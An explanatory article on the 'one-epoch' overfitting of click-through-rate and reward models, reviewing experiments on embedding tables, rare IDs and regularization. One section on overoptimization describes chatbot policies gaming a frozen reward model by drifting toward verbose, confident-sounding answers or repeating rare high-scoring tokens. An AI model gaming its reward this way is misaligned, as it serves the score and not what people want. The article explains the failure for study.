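# Why reward models and click models overfit after one epoch

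## What are click models and reward models, and what is overfitting?

A click model, or click-through-rate (CTR) model, predicts the probability that a particular user will click a particular item, such as an advertisement. A reward model scores responses written by an AI system, so that the ones people prefer score higher. Advertising platforms use click models to decide what to show, and AI developers use reward models to train chatbots. Developers in both fields usually train on each example only once. A second epoch, meaning a second full pass over the training data, tends to make predictions on new data worse. In click models, these predictions often get worse abruptly as the second epoch begins. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) named this pattern the one-epoch phenomenon in *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*.

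### How a click model works

*Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (Zhou, Song et al., 2017) describes the display advertising system of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. When a user opens the site, the system first picks candidate advertisements, and a click model then estimates the probability that the user will click each one. In pay-per-click advertising, the platform ranks candidates by the advertiser's bid multiplied by that probability, so errors in the estimate directly affect revenue.

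An impression is one showing of one advertisement to one user. Suppose a user who recently looked at a tote bag and a leather handbag is shown an advertisement for a new handbag. The click model receives a list of IDs for the user's gender and age band, the products and shops she has visited, the advertised product, its shop, and the time. It receives no picture or description of the handbag. The gender field has two possible values, while the field for visited products has around a billion, of which a single impression may contain a thousand.

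The prediction then takes four steps.

1. Every ID has its own row in an embedding table, a stored vector of learned numbers. The model looks up the rows for the IDs in this impression. In Alibaba's model each row holds 12 numbers.
2. Users have histories of different lengths, so the model sums or averages the rows for visited products into a single vector. (The Deep Interest Network weights them by relevance to the advertisement, so that the tote bag counts for more than a child's coat.)
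3. The model joins the vectors from all 16 groups of features end to end, which makes 192 numbers, and passes them through a few dense layers. These layers are the shared network. They are the same for every user and every advertisement.
4. The shared network produces a number z, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes it into a click probability p between 0 and 1.

Training compares p with what the user did. With y = 1 for a click and y = 0 for no click, the cross-entropy loss is

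−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Suppose p was 0.02. The cross-entropy loss is 0.02 if the user ignores the handbag and 3.9 if she clicks, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident errors.

The gradient of this loss with respect to z is p − y, which is −0.98 here after a click. Backpropagation uses this error to adjust the shared network and the rows from step 1, including the handbag's, so that the same impression would now get a higher probability. Ordinary gradient descent leaves all other rows unchanged. If a product appears in three batches in an epoch, its row is updated three times, while the shared network is updated in every batch.

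Most of a click model's parameters are in its tables. Lettich and Gupta (2026) report in *Beyond One Epoch* that the tables in modern systems have several orders of magnitude more parameters than the dense layers. The gap is large even in the small model that Zhang and colleagues used for their experiments. Its tables hold about 180 million numbers (22.1 million IDs with 8 numbers each), while its dense layers hold fewer than 30,000.

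### How a reward model works

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training chatbots. People compare responses, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to build its InstructGPT models.

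In one comparison, the prompt asks for a story about a wise frog, a language model writes two, and a paid labeler prefers the first. The reward model is a language model whose developers have replaced the final layer, which would predict the next word, with one that outputs a single number. It processes the prompt with the first story and outputs r_chosen, then processes the prompt with the second story and outputs r_rejected. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the number usually comes from the network's internal state at the last token (word or word fragment) of the response, where the network can draw on the whole text.

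The step from scores to probabilities uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength s and sets the probability that i beats j at s_i/(s_i + s_j). Write each strength as e^r, divide top and bottom by the winner's term, and the probability becomes σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss for the comparison is therefore

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

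The difference inside the brackets is the score margin. The loss is 0.69 for a margin of 0, 0.05 for a margin of 3 in the right direction, and 3.05 for a margin of 3 in the wrong direction. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on differences between rewards, so Ouyang and colleagues afterwards shifted the scores to make responses written by labelers average 0.

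An update raises r_chosen and lowers r_rejected, with a strength of 1 − σ(margin), by changing weights that the model uses for every prompt. Some developers save computation by training only a small set of added weights, as Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) did in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, but the model also uses those weights for every prompt.

This loss has the same form as the click model's. The loss is −log σ(z) for a clicked impression, and a comparison uses the same formula with the margin in place of z. Neither loss ever reaches zero, so the model can always reduce its training loss a little more by becoming more confident about examples it already gets right.

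### Measuring performance on new data

A model can reach a low training loss by learning general patterns or by memorizing the examples. To tell these apart, developers test it on held-out data, which they never use for updates. The choice of held-out data determines what the test measures. Zhang and colleagues trained on one day's advertising traffic and tested on the next day's. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so that no customer contributed to both the training and held-out data, and in a separate experiment they held out whole groups of labelers.

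The standard score for click models is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random clicked example above a random unclicked one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Some teams compute AUC within each user's impressions and then average the results across users, because a platform has to order advertisements for one user at a time. Zhou and colleagues consider a gain of even 0.001 worth deploying in a large commercial system.

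The usual score for reward models is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Guessing gives 50%. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% on labelers from their training groups and 69.6% on labelers from a held-out group. The training labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, which suggests that much of the remaining error is disagreement among people. That rate is not a strict ceiling, since a model that predicts the majority view can match individual labelers more often than they match one another.

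AUC and pairwise accuracy depend only on order, whereas cross-entropy also depends on confidence. If a reward model doubled all its margins, its accuracy would stay the same, but its loss on badly misjudged pairs would nearly double. So the loss can get worse well before the accuracy does. For example, in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), validation loss (the loss on held-out images) was lowest around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.13, but accuracy on the same images fell only from 74.8% to 73.6% between epochs 6 and 9.

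### Gradual and sudden overfitting

That image model was overfitting, meaning its fit to the training data kept improving while its performance on held-out data got worse. Image models usually overfit gradually. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the example of a network trained to tell plus signs from circles using only 12 noisy pictures. Its validation loss falls to 0.456 at epoch 277, then drifts up to 0.573 by epoch 400, when the network correctly classifies all 12 training pictures and 72.7% of the held-out ones. Test error can also fall again after rising, as *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) shows for an image network trained with a fifth of its labels randomized.

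Click models behave differently from vision models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, held-out AUC rises through the first epoch and drops at the start of the second. Biçici and Çetinyamaç (2026) draw the same contrast with vision in *Mitigating Early Training Collapse in CTR Models*, based on their work on advertising data at Huawei.

An epoch is one pass over the data, so the number of updates in it depends on the dataset and the batch size. The plus-and-circle network processes all 12 pictures at every update, so 277 epochs are 277 updates. Zhang and colleagues' click model processes ten million examples in batches of 1,024, so its first epoch takes about 9,800 updates. Measured in updates, the click model trains for far longer before it starts to overfit. It is odd that overfitting starts at the epoch boundary, because neither the architecture nor the loss formula changes there. The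 only change is that every example from then on is a replay, meaning that its label has already altered the model.

"Overfits after one epoch" is ambiguous because held-out loss could have jumped at the start of the second epoch or risen gradually throughout it. A developer who measures the loss only at the end of each epoch will see a higher value after the second in both cases, and would need measurements within the epoch to tell them apart. Lambert says the most common practice is to train reward models for a single epoch to avoid overfitting, which would be sensible in either case.

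### What the two tasks have in common, and where they differ

Both kinds of model learn from noisy yes-or-no labels. A click records what one person did at one moment, and the same person might have scrolled past an hour later. A preference label records one labeler's choice, and another labeler would often have chosen differently.

Both kinds of model are also very large relative to their training data, and most of the specific things in that data are rare. In Zhang and colleagues' ten million examples, each gender value appears 3.4 million times on average, but each advertised product appears only 11 times. The less frequent half of all IDs accounts for 2.5% of occurrences. An ID's support is the number of training examples it appears in, and most IDs have low support. Preference data is similarly thin. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on rankings for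 33,000 prompts. PRISM, one of the two public datasets that Verhoeven and colleagues study, has 57,900 preference pairs across 27,200 conversation turns, or about two pairs per turn.

Click models and reward models differ mainly in what they start from. A click model starts with no information about a new product. It learns the product's row entirely from the labels of impressions containing that ID, and the rows for two handbags have no built-in resemblance. A reward model starts from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, so two differently worded requests for a frog story will produce similar internal states before anyone has labeled a comparison. No part of the network belongs to one prompt, so there is no obvious counterpart to the handbag's row where a single label could be stored. The reward model could still memorize, since shared weights can also store details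 of individual examples.

Language models have an embedding table for their tokens, but it has comparatively few rows, and the common ones recur in all sorts of text. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave small language models extra tables indexed by the last two or three tokens, so that even rare phrases could have learned vectors largely to themselves. When these models were trained repeatedly on the same text, the gap between training and validation loss widened in steps, with most of each step coming just after an epoch boundary. The same network without the extra tables showed only a small gap. These models predicted the next token, and a model of preferences may not behave the same way. Still, the experiment changed little except the tables, so it gives good reason to suspect that lookup tables affect how suddenly performance falls.

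### Overfitting and overoptimization

Another known failure involving reward models, overoptimization, happens later. Once the reward model is finished, developers freeze it and train a policy, the chatbot itself, to earn high scores from it. The scores are an imperfect stand-in for what people want, so past some point they keep rising while the real quality of the policy's responses declines. Lambert gives the examples of policies that drift towards verbose, confident-sounding answers or repeat rare tokens that happen to score well. The common phrase "reward model overoptimization" can be confusing, because the policy is what has been overoptimized, while the reward model's weights stay fixed.

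Overfitting arises when the reward model is trained, and it shows up as a gap in performance between the comparisons the model trained on and those it did not. Overoptimization arises when a policy is trained against the reward model, so it needs a different remedy. Ouyang and colleagues limited overoptimization by penalizing the policy for straying from its starting model, but that penalty does not fix a reward model that has already overfitted. Even a perfect score on held-out comparisons would not make a reward model safe to optimize against, since a policy can produce text unlike anything in those comparisons.

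The two failures can still be connected. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that a reward model that has memorized shortcuts in its dataset may then reward a policy for using them. Lambert lists overfitting as one of several possible sources of the errors that policies exploit, and says it is an open question which source causes which failure. But a second epoch can damage a reward model before any policy exists, and held-out comparisons are enough to detect the damage.

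## What happens to click models in the second epoch?

The test performance of click models falls in the second epoch and usually falls further in the third and fourth. Engineers ran into this drop several years before anyone studied it.

### Early sightings

Zhou and colleagues encountered overfitting after one epoch while building the Deep Interest Network. They trained on two weeks of Alibaba's advertising traffic, about 2 billion impressions, and tested on the following day's traffic. Adding 0.6 billion product IDs raised held-out AUC during the first epoch, but performance then dropped rapidly unless they used regularization (a restraint on how closely a model fits its training data). They designed a regularizer to overcome the drop.

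"Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction" reports no serious overfitting on two public data sets, Amazon Electronics and MovieLens, and attributes this to their smaller number of IDs, about 100,000. But a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may also explain the result. The model was trained on the public data with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, and on Alibaba's traffic with Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent history of its gradients and usually learns faster.

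*Open Benchmarking for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) provides less direct evidence. It compares 24 click models, using more than 7,000 training runs, and lists the number of epochs for each tuned model. On Avazu, a public data set of mobile advertising clicks, the number is one for 21 of the 24 models. On Criteo, a public advertising data set of similar size, it is one for only three models, and 20 or more for four. Zhu and colleagues split both data sets at random, so the training and test examples came from the same days, and changes in users' habits can't explain why a second epoch didn't help on Avazu. Still, an epoch count doesn't show whether performance fell suddenly or merely stopped rising.

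### The first dedicated study

Zhang and colleagues began with Alibaba's production click model, which has hundreds of feature fields. Its held-out AUC dropped sharply at the start of the second epoch, and again at the start of later ones. Because that model was heavily tailored to Alibaba's own applications, Zhang and colleagues built a much simpler one to find out what the drop depends on.

The simple model has seven feature fields: the user's age and gender, the IDs and categories of products she has clicked before, the ID and category of the advertised product, and a scene ID for the context. Its ten million examples, which contain about 22 million distinct IDs, are a random sample of about 1% of one day's traffic, and the test examples are 0.1% of the next day's. The shared network has layers of 200, 80 and 1 units. They trained it for ten epochs using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001.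 (The learning rate scales the size of every update.)

The fall appeared in this model too, and it also appeared on two smaller public data sets, Amazon Books (150,016 examples) and Taobao (987,648 examples). So it can happen without an elaborate model or Alibaba's advertising data.

### Which parts of the model matter

Zhang and colleagues then changed the simple model, generally one setting at a time, and compared the held-out AUC curves.

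Logistic regression, an older kind of click model, stores one weight for each ID, adds up the weights of the IDs in an impression and turns the sum into a probability. It has no shared network. It overfitted slightly, without a sudden drop, across the learning rates and optimizers tested.

**Embedding size.** Logistic regression has far fewer parameters than a model with 8 numbers per ID, so the deep model's performance might have fallen because the model was larger. Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying the embedding size, down to a single number per ID. At that size the deep model has roughly as many parameters as logistic regression, but it passes the numbers through a shared network instead of adding them up, and its performance still fell. In *Adaptive Regularization for Large-Scale Sparse Feature Embedding Models*, Li and Lyu (2025), also at Alibaba, trained a more complex network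 on iPinYou, a data set of advertising logs, with embedding sizes of 16, 32, 64 and 128. AUC fell by between 0.018 and 0.023 in the second epoch, with no trend across sizes.

**Width and depth.** Changing the number of units in the hidden layers, or the number of layers, made no clear difference.

The **activation function** is the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies to its input. Zhang and colleagues tried four (Dice, sigmoid, ReLU and PReLU), and the fall was almost the same with each.

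**Batch size.** This had no significant effect either.

**Optimizer.** Adam and RMSprop, another optimizer that rescales each weight's steps, mostly learned faster than SGD and were more prone to the fall.

An extremely small learning rate made the second-epoch fall in performance less obvious, and at 0.0000001 the fall disappeared, but the model was worse. Adam changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so over the 9,800 or so updates in an epoch, a weight in the shared network could move by only about 0.001. A model that has barely moved from its random starting point has little performance to lose, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems about how to prevent the fall. Biçici and Çetinyamaç tried a more practical reduction at Huawei, on data sets with hundreds of millions of examples. Their AUC improved by 0.15%, but the model still deteriorated early.

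**Weight decay.** This shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, so that weights stay large only if the data keep pushing them up. It neither improved the model nor softened the fall. (Li and Lyu later had more success on most of their data sets by applying weight decay to the embedding rows alone and tuning its strength.)

**Dropout** switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely on particular combinations of them. Zhang and colleagues put a dropout layer before each of the three dense layers, but none of the dropout rates they tried helped. Zhou and colleagues had earlier dropped half of the IDs in each example instead, which prevented rapid overfitting but slowed learning.

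Three of these changes affected the fall: removing the shared network, using a slower optimizer and cutting the learning rate. None of them gave a better model than one epoch of ordinary training. Removing the most fine-grained ID features from the input also stopped the fall, but it too lowered AUC. Zhang and colleagues concluded that one epoch with well-chosen settings was the best option they had, which would explain why industrial models are usually trained for one epoch.

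The comparison with logistic regression shows that a large table with one number per ID isn't enough to cause a sudden fall, but it doesn't show that dense layers are necessary. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark includes factorization machines, which learn a vector for each ID and score pairs of IDs by multiplying their vectors together, without any dense layers. On Avazu, the basic factorization machine and three of its variants each took one epoch, like the deep models, while logistic regression took 26. Epoch counts alone don't show whether the factorization machines fell suddenly. If they did, the cause may be that learned ID vectors are multiplied by other learned numbers, whether or not those numbers belong to a dense network.

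### How large the fall is

Zhang and colleagues present their results mainly as curves. Li and Lyu give numbers for four data sets:

- **Avazu** has 40 million impressions of mobile advertisements over about ten days, with 22 ID fields.
- **iPinYou** has 19.5 million records from an advertising bidding platform, with 16 fields.
- **LZD** is a private sample of 25 million records from Alibaba's sponsored search, with 13 fields.
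- **Amazon Electronics** has about 3 million examples and only 3 fields. It contains product reviews instead of clicks, and the task is to predict which product a user will review next.

They trained a plain network with three hidden layers for four epochs, using Adam and no regularization, and averaged the test AUC over three runs. Lettich and Gupta, at Meta, ran a similar test on Avazu, Amazon Electronics and MovieLens. They used a more elaborate shared network and averaged over five runs. MovieLens has 20 million film ratings, and their model predicted whether a rating would be at least four stars.

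| Data set | Study | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avazu | Li and Lyu | 0.7461 | 0.7205 | 0.7014 | 0.6883 |
| Avazu | Lettich and Gupta | 0.7405 | 0.7148 | 0.6976 | 0.6837 |
| iPinYou | Li and Lyu | 0.7515 | 0.7304 | 0.7061 | 0.7014 |
| LZD | Li and Lyu | 0.7118 | 0.6613 | 0.6252 | 0.6065 |
| MovieLens | Lettich and Gupta | 0.6766 | 0.6436 | 0.5926 | 0.5097 |
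| Amazon Electronics | Li and Lyu | 0.8482 | 0.8548 | 0.8335 | 0.8180 |
| Amazon Electronics | Lettich and Gupta | 0.8523 | 0.8594 | 0.8403 | 0.8233 |

On Avazu, the two teams found almost the same fall in the second epoch, 0.0256 and 0.0257, despite using different networks, batch sizes and learning rates. The standard deviation in Li and Lyu's runs was about 0.003, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the fall. Their Avazu model lost about a tenth of its advantage over random guessing in the second epoch. By the end of the fourth, nearly a quarter of the advantage was gone on Avazu, about half on LZD and almost all on MovieLens.

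These results also complicate Zhou and colleagues' report of no serious overfitting on MovieLens. Zhou and colleagues used SGD, gave their model film IDs and categories but no user IDs, and tested it on a random group of users. Lettich and Gupta used Adam, included user IDs, and tested on the latest ratings. Whether a model's performance falls therefore depends on the features and training method as well as the data set.

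The optimizer can greatly change how much AUC falls. Li and Lyu repeated their runs with Adagrad, which shrinks the steps for a weight as its past gradients accumulate. On iPinYou, the plain network's AUC fell from 0.7593 to 0.6507 in the second epoch, about five times the fall with Adam. But on Avazu, it fell slightly less with Adagrad than with Adam.

A difference of a few hundredths in AUC is large by commercial standards. The second-epoch fall of 0.0256 on Avazu is about 25 times the 0.001 gain that Zhou and colleagues consider worth deploying, a threshold that Zhu and colleagues also find in work from Google, Microsoft and Huawei. In a rare comparison of AUC with business results, Zhou and colleagues report that their finished model beat Alibaba's previous one by 0.0113 in offline AUC. In a live test lasting almost a month, it increased the click-through rate by up to 10.0% and revenue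 per thousand impressions by up to 3.8%. These results suggest that a company would notice a loss of 0.0256, although the same ratio of AUC to business results can't be applied to Avazu, because Zhou and colleagues used different data and averaged AUCs calculated within each user.

The predicted probabilities get worse along with the ranking. On Avazu, Lettich and Gupta found that test cross-entropy was 4.5% higher after two epochs than after one, and 13.9% higher after four.

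### The exception on Amazon Electronics

The Amazon Electronics dataset is an exception. When Li and Lyu trained on it with Adam, AUC rose from 0.8482 to 0.8548 in the second epoch and fell only in the third. All four network designs they tested improved in the second epoch, although for one of them the gain was within the noise. Lettich and Gupta found the same rise and later fall, so the exception doesn't come from one team's code.

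This exception depends on the optimizer and the metric. When Li and Lyu used Adagrad, all four networks got slightly worse in the second epoch, with the plain network's AUC falling from 0.8438 to 0.8402. The Adam runs also look better by AUC than by cross-entropy. In Lettich and Gupta's experiment, AUC rose by 0.0071 in the second epoch while cross-entropy hardly changed. The model ranked products better, but its probabilities were no better overall, probably because it had also become overconfident. After the third epoch cross-entropy was 28.5% higher than after the first, and after the fourth it had almost doubled, even though AUC was still above 0.82.

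Nobody has isolated why click models can train for a second epoch on Amazon Electronics without the usual drop in performance. The first epoch may be too short. At Li and Lyu's batch size, it takes about 1,300 updates, compared with about 14,000 on Avazu, so the model may have more left to learn when the second epoch begins. But Zhang and colleagues saw the usual drop on Amazon Books, where an epoch took at most about 1,200 updates.

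A more promising difference between the two Amazon data sets is how often each ID appears. In Amazon Books, a user appears in two examples and an advertised product in 1.75 on average. In Amazon Electronics, the training file has about 14 examples per user and 41 per product, and according to Zhou and colleagues every user and product has more than five reviews. But iPinYou models get worse in the second epoch even though the rarest kind of ID in that data set, the IP address, appears about 28 times on average. Many of those addresses may still appear only once or twice, which a minimum of five reviews would rule out.

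### Reports from production systems

The drop at the start of the second epoch is also a concern at industrial scale, where data sets are much larger than the public ones. *EST* (2026) describes a click model intended to replace one that had trained on several trillion examples over several years. The paper treats the drop as a common problem in recommendation systems, and its training procedure includes a step to avoid it.

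Pinterest's advertising models, which predict conversions such as purchases after seeing an advertisement, are nearly a counterexample. According to *The Evolution of Embedding Table Optimization and Multi-Epoch Training* (2025), Pinterest's engineers trained one for two epochs on 110 days of data and tested it on the next day's. Test loss rose a little at the epoch boundary, then fell, and was lower at the end of the second epoch than at the end of the first. (The paper reports a rise of 0.13% and an eventual improvement of 1.38%, but the absolute changes it gives are almost equal, so one of the percentages is probably a misprint.) The engineers suggest that the model was resilient because it had diverse features, made many IDs share embedding rows, and learned from several kinds of label at once, but they didn't test these explanations separately. The amount of overfitting also varied between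 the outcomes the model predicts, so total loss can improve while predictions of one outcome get worse.

### Is "one-epoch" the right name?

The name suggests both that performance drops suddenly when the second epoch begins and that one epoch is the best amount of training. Usually both are true, but not always. Pinterest's model had a small rise in loss between the first and second epochs but still gained from the second. On Amazon Electronics, training with Adam gives a better AUC after two epochs than after one. Lettich and Gupta still count that data set as showing the phenomenon because its validation loss rises at an epoch boundary.

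The end-of-epoch figures in the table can't show how suddenly a model's performance drops. The evidence that it drops suddenly comes from measurements made during training, such as the curves published by Zhang and colleagues, who also found new drops at the start of later epochs. They suggest that "each-epoch phenomenon" might describe the broader pattern. "One-epoch" is therefore a fair name for the usual case, but it shouldn't be read as a rule for when to stop training.

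The rise in validation loss at the epoch boundary can occur without the same batches repeating in the same order. Lettich and Gupta reshuffled the training examples independently on every pass, so the second epoch had new batches in a new order, and validation loss still rose.

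## Do rarely seen IDs memorize their labels?

The most common explanation for the second-epoch fall is that the embedding tables overfit. *Multi-Epoch Learning for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (Liu, Fan et al., 2023) suggested that this happens because most IDs are rare. *Multi-Epoch learning with Data Augmentation for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction* (Fan, Liu et al., 2024) argued that the row for a rare ID learns from only a few examples, while the shared network learns from all of them. The row can then memorize the labels of its few examples, including whatever was accidental about them.

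### One handbag, one click

Suppose 2% of users would click an advertisement for a certain handbag. The training data contain one impression of it, and that user happened to click. Before the update, the model correctly predicts p = 0.02. The gradient is −0.98, so the update moves the handbag's row in the direction that raises z. If z rises by 0.5, the model then predicts 3.3%.

A second handbag is equally attractive, but the one user who saw it didn't click. Its gradient is only 0.02, so under plain SGD its prediction stays close to 2%. Adam would move both rows by roughly the same distance, in opposite directions. The two rows now differ only by chance.

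Further passes make this worse. With a single clicked example, the loss keeps falling as z rises, so each pass pushes the row in the same direction again. By contrast, the row for a handbag with 1,000 impressions and 20 clicks settles at the right value, because the pushes cancel at p = 0.02. The clicks push z up with a total force of 20 × 0.98 = 19.6, and the other 980 impressions push it down with 980 × 0.02 = 19.6.

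A real prediction also depends on the user, the shop and the category, so the row only has to capture how this handbag differs from similar ones. But one example isn't enough to distinguish that difference from chance.

Lettich and Gupta estimate the error with a simplified model in which each row is a single number, the average of its ID's labels. If the labels vary around the ID's true value with variance ν², and the ID appears in N examples, the row's error has variance ν²/N. At a click rate of 2%, one label has a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The typical error is then 0.14 after one example, which is seven times the click rate. After 11 examples it is 0.042, still twice the click rate. Reducing it to a tenth of the click rate takes 4,900 examples.

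### How rare the IDs are

Few IDs get close to that many examples. The table gives the support of some fields in Alibaba's advertising sample (from Zhang and colleagues) and in iPinYou (from Li and Lyu).

| Data set | Field | Distinct IDs | Average appearances per ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Products the user clicked before | 21,925,711 | 23 |
| Alibaba | Advertised product | 880,613 | 11 |
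| Alibaba | Category of advertised product | 8,223 | 1,224 |
| Alibaba | User's age band | 10 | 1,007,307 |
| iPinYou | IP address | 704,966 | 28 |
| iPinYou | Advertising slot | 180,696 | 108 |
| iPinYou | Website domain | 51,322 | 380 |
| iPinYou | City | 372 | 52,409 |

A few very common IDs pull the averages above the typical ID's count. Across all the fields in Alibaba's sample, an ID appears 50 times on average, but the rarer half of IDs account for only 2.5% of appearances, or about 2.5 per ID on average. Pinterest's data are similarly lopsided, with 0.74% of advertising campaign IDs accounting for half of all appearances (Qiu, Su and colleagues, 2025, *The Evolution of Embedding Table Optimization and Multi-Epoch Training in Pinterest Ads*).

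### Removing the rare IDs

If the rows of rare IDs cause the fall, a model without them shouldn't have one. Zhang and colleagues tested this in three ways.

The filtering experiment kept only the most frequent fraction m of IDs and replaced the rest with one default ID, whose row learns from a huge number of examples. The fall weakened as m shrank and disappeared at m = 0.0001, which leaves about 2,200 of the 22 million IDs.

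They hashed all the IDs into a smaller set of rows, so that several unrelated IDs shared a row and the row was trained on all their examples. Again, fewer rows meant a smaller fall.

**Dropping fields.** The fine-grained features whose removal stopped the fall were the two product-ID fields. The categories, age, gender and context stayed in.

All three changes lowered the best AUC the model could reach, so the rare rows hold useful information along with the noise. For example, one click on an obscure handbag is some evidence, though weak, that people like it.

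These changes also make the tables smaller, but that is unlikely to be why they work, since the fall still occurred when each row held only one number. The number of examples for each row seems to matter more than the number of parameters.

Li and Lyu ran a more targeted test on iPinYou, where the IP address is the sparsest field and most of the others are fairly dense. They filtered only that field, and test AUC in the later epochs became stable as they kept fewer addresses. When they removed the field entirely, AUC at the end of the first epoch dropped from 0.7498 to 0.7429. That drop comes from a single run, but it is about three times the standard deviation they report for the same kind of model. A second epoch on iPinYou with no measures against overfitting lowers AUC by about 0.021. The IP address therefore seems to cause most of the second-epoch drop, even though including it improves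 a model trained for one epoch. Li and Lyu suggest that an IP address works as a rough stand-in for a user.

Removing sparse features doesn't always hurt a model. At Huawei, Biçici and Çetinyamaç removed fields that had many distinct values and carried little signal. AUC rose by 0.33%, and the model could usefully train for three or four epochs instead of two. When they kept the fields but merged the infrequent values into one shared token, AUC rose by only 0.04%. *Monolith* (2022), which describes a real-time recommendation system, likewise argues that dropping IDs that appear only a few times doesn't harm the model. I don't think these results conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who had to discard nearly every ID to eliminate the fall in performance completely. The effect presumably depends on how much a developer discards and how informative it was. Zhou and colleagues, who had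 0.6 billion product IDs, found that a frequency filter reduced overfitting somewhat but discarded most of the rare IDs, which they thought a better method could use.

### Restraining the rare IDs instead

Qiu and colleagues kept the rare IDs but lowered their learning rates. They multiplied the learning rate for each ID's row by log(F + 1), where F is the number of times the ID has appeared so far, and divided by the largest such value in the table. If the most common ID has appeared a million times, an ID appearing for the first time gets 5% of the full learning rate.

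The results varied between the outcomes that Pinterest's model predicts. For the probability that a user who clicks will add the product to a cart, the slower learning rates cut the jump in test loss at the epoch boundary from 1.19% to 0.23%. For the probability that a user who clicks will buy, they cut it only from 0.75% to 0.65%. On a second, larger data set, slower learning gave no real improvement for purchases, the outcome with the fewest positive labels. But this is a weaker test of the memorization account than it looks, because the published procedure scales each row's gradient before passing it to Adam. Adam largely cancels out steady changes in gradient size, so the rare rows may have slowed down less than the formula implies.

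Cart additions by users who saw an advertisement without clicking are about four times as common as cart additions after a click. For the more common outcome, the baseline model's loss fell by 0.37% at the epoch boundary instead of rising. An ID can appear in many examples but have very few positive labels, so counting its appearances can overstate how well the data constrain its embedding row.

Zhou and colleagues tried a method that penalizes frequent IDs more heavily, and it did worse than the frequency filter. This is what we would expect if the rows for rare IDs are the ones that need regularization.

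### Do the rows really store labels?

*Mixed Dimension Embeddings with Application to Memory-Efficient Recommendation Systems* (2019) disputes this idea, arguing that embeddings are quite resilient to overfitting if developers tune training properly, and that rare rows waste parameters more than they overfit. This may well be true of one well-tuned epoch. But if rare rows only wasted parameters, they would be harmless in later epochs too, and filtering them out wouldn't stabilize the model.

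Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence that rows store labels. They tested how easily a logistic regression could separate clicked from unclicked examples using only the embedding rows. In the second epoch, training examples suddenly became easier to separate using the rows for advertised products and previously clicked products, but not using the rows for age, gender or product category. Test examples did not become easier to separate. The rows of the sparse fields had evidently retained something about the particular examples that trained them.

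Fan and colleagues controlled one part of the model at a time, using Amazon book reviews. The model didn't overfit when they froze the embedding tables at their random starting values or reset them at the start of each epoch. When they did the same to the shared network instead, the model overfitted severely. They concluded that the embeddings are the primary cause, but I would draw a narrower conclusion. Tables that stay random or are reset contain no labels from an earlier pass, so the experiment shows that the model needs those stored labels to overfit badly, but not how the labels cause the overfitting.

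### Li and Lyu's theory

Li and Lyu offer a mathematical argument based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. Take the T training examples, discard their real labels and give each one a label ε of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Find the model h in the family whose outputs best agree with the coin tosses, then average that agreement over all possible tosses:

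R = E[ max over h of (1/T) Σ ε_t h(x_t) ].

If a family of models can fit any set of labels chosen by coin toss, a good fit to the real labels is poor evidence that the model has found a real pattern. Statisticians use R to bound how far error on new data can exceed error on the training data.

A small example shows how support affects R. Suppose the model stores one number per product, anywhere between −B and B, and there are four impressions. If they show four different products, each number can match its own coin toss, so R = B. If they all show the same product, one number has to serve all four tosses, so R is 0.375B.

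For a click model with S fields, Li and Lyu derive the upper bound

R ≤ K √(S/T) √(Σ‖e‖²).

The sum runs over every row e in every table, and ‖e‖², the row's squared norm, is the sum of the squares of its numbers. K depends on the depth of the shared network and the size of its weights. If every row's norm doubles, the bound doubles. Training tends to increase these norms because more confidence in the correct label always lowers the cross-entropy loss, and Li and Lyu attribute the fall in performance to this growth.

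They then ask how best to divide a fixed total of squared norm among the rows. Suppose an ID appears in m examples, and let φ(τ) be the lowest average loss on those examples when the row's squared norm is at most τ. The problem is to minimize Σ m φ(τ) while keeping Στ at or below a budget C. At the best division, an extra unit of budget must reduce the total loss by the same amount, μ, whichever row receives it. Otherwise it would pay to move budget from one row to another. So for every row

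−m φ′(τ) = μ, and therefore −φ′(τ) = μ/m.

The quantity −φ′(τ) is the strength of the penalty that would hold the row at that length, so the optimal penalty is inversely proportional to the ID's frequency. The penalty for an ID with 10 examples should be 1,000 times as strong as the penalty for an ID with 10,000.

This amounts to adding the same penalty, μ‖e‖², to the total loss for every row. The penalty is divided among an ID's examples, so the fewer examples an ID has, the larger the penalty on each, up to the full amount for an ID with only one.

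Li and Lyu tested the rule on iPinYou by sorting IP addresses into five groups by frequency. With a constant weight decay on all embedding rows, AUC after four epochs was 0.7500. AUC rose to 0.7635 when they made the decay depend on frequency for the four rarer groups, and to 0.7725 when they included the most frequent group. So part of the gain came from reducing the decay on common addresses.

The rule therefore looks like good practical advice, but the theory is much weaker as an explanation of the fall. An upper bound on error can rise while the error falls, and Lettich and Gupta trained models whose row norms grew freely as validation loss improved. Li and Lyu found that test AUC on Avazu was lower where the norms were larger, but both change during training, so this doesn't show that one causes the other.

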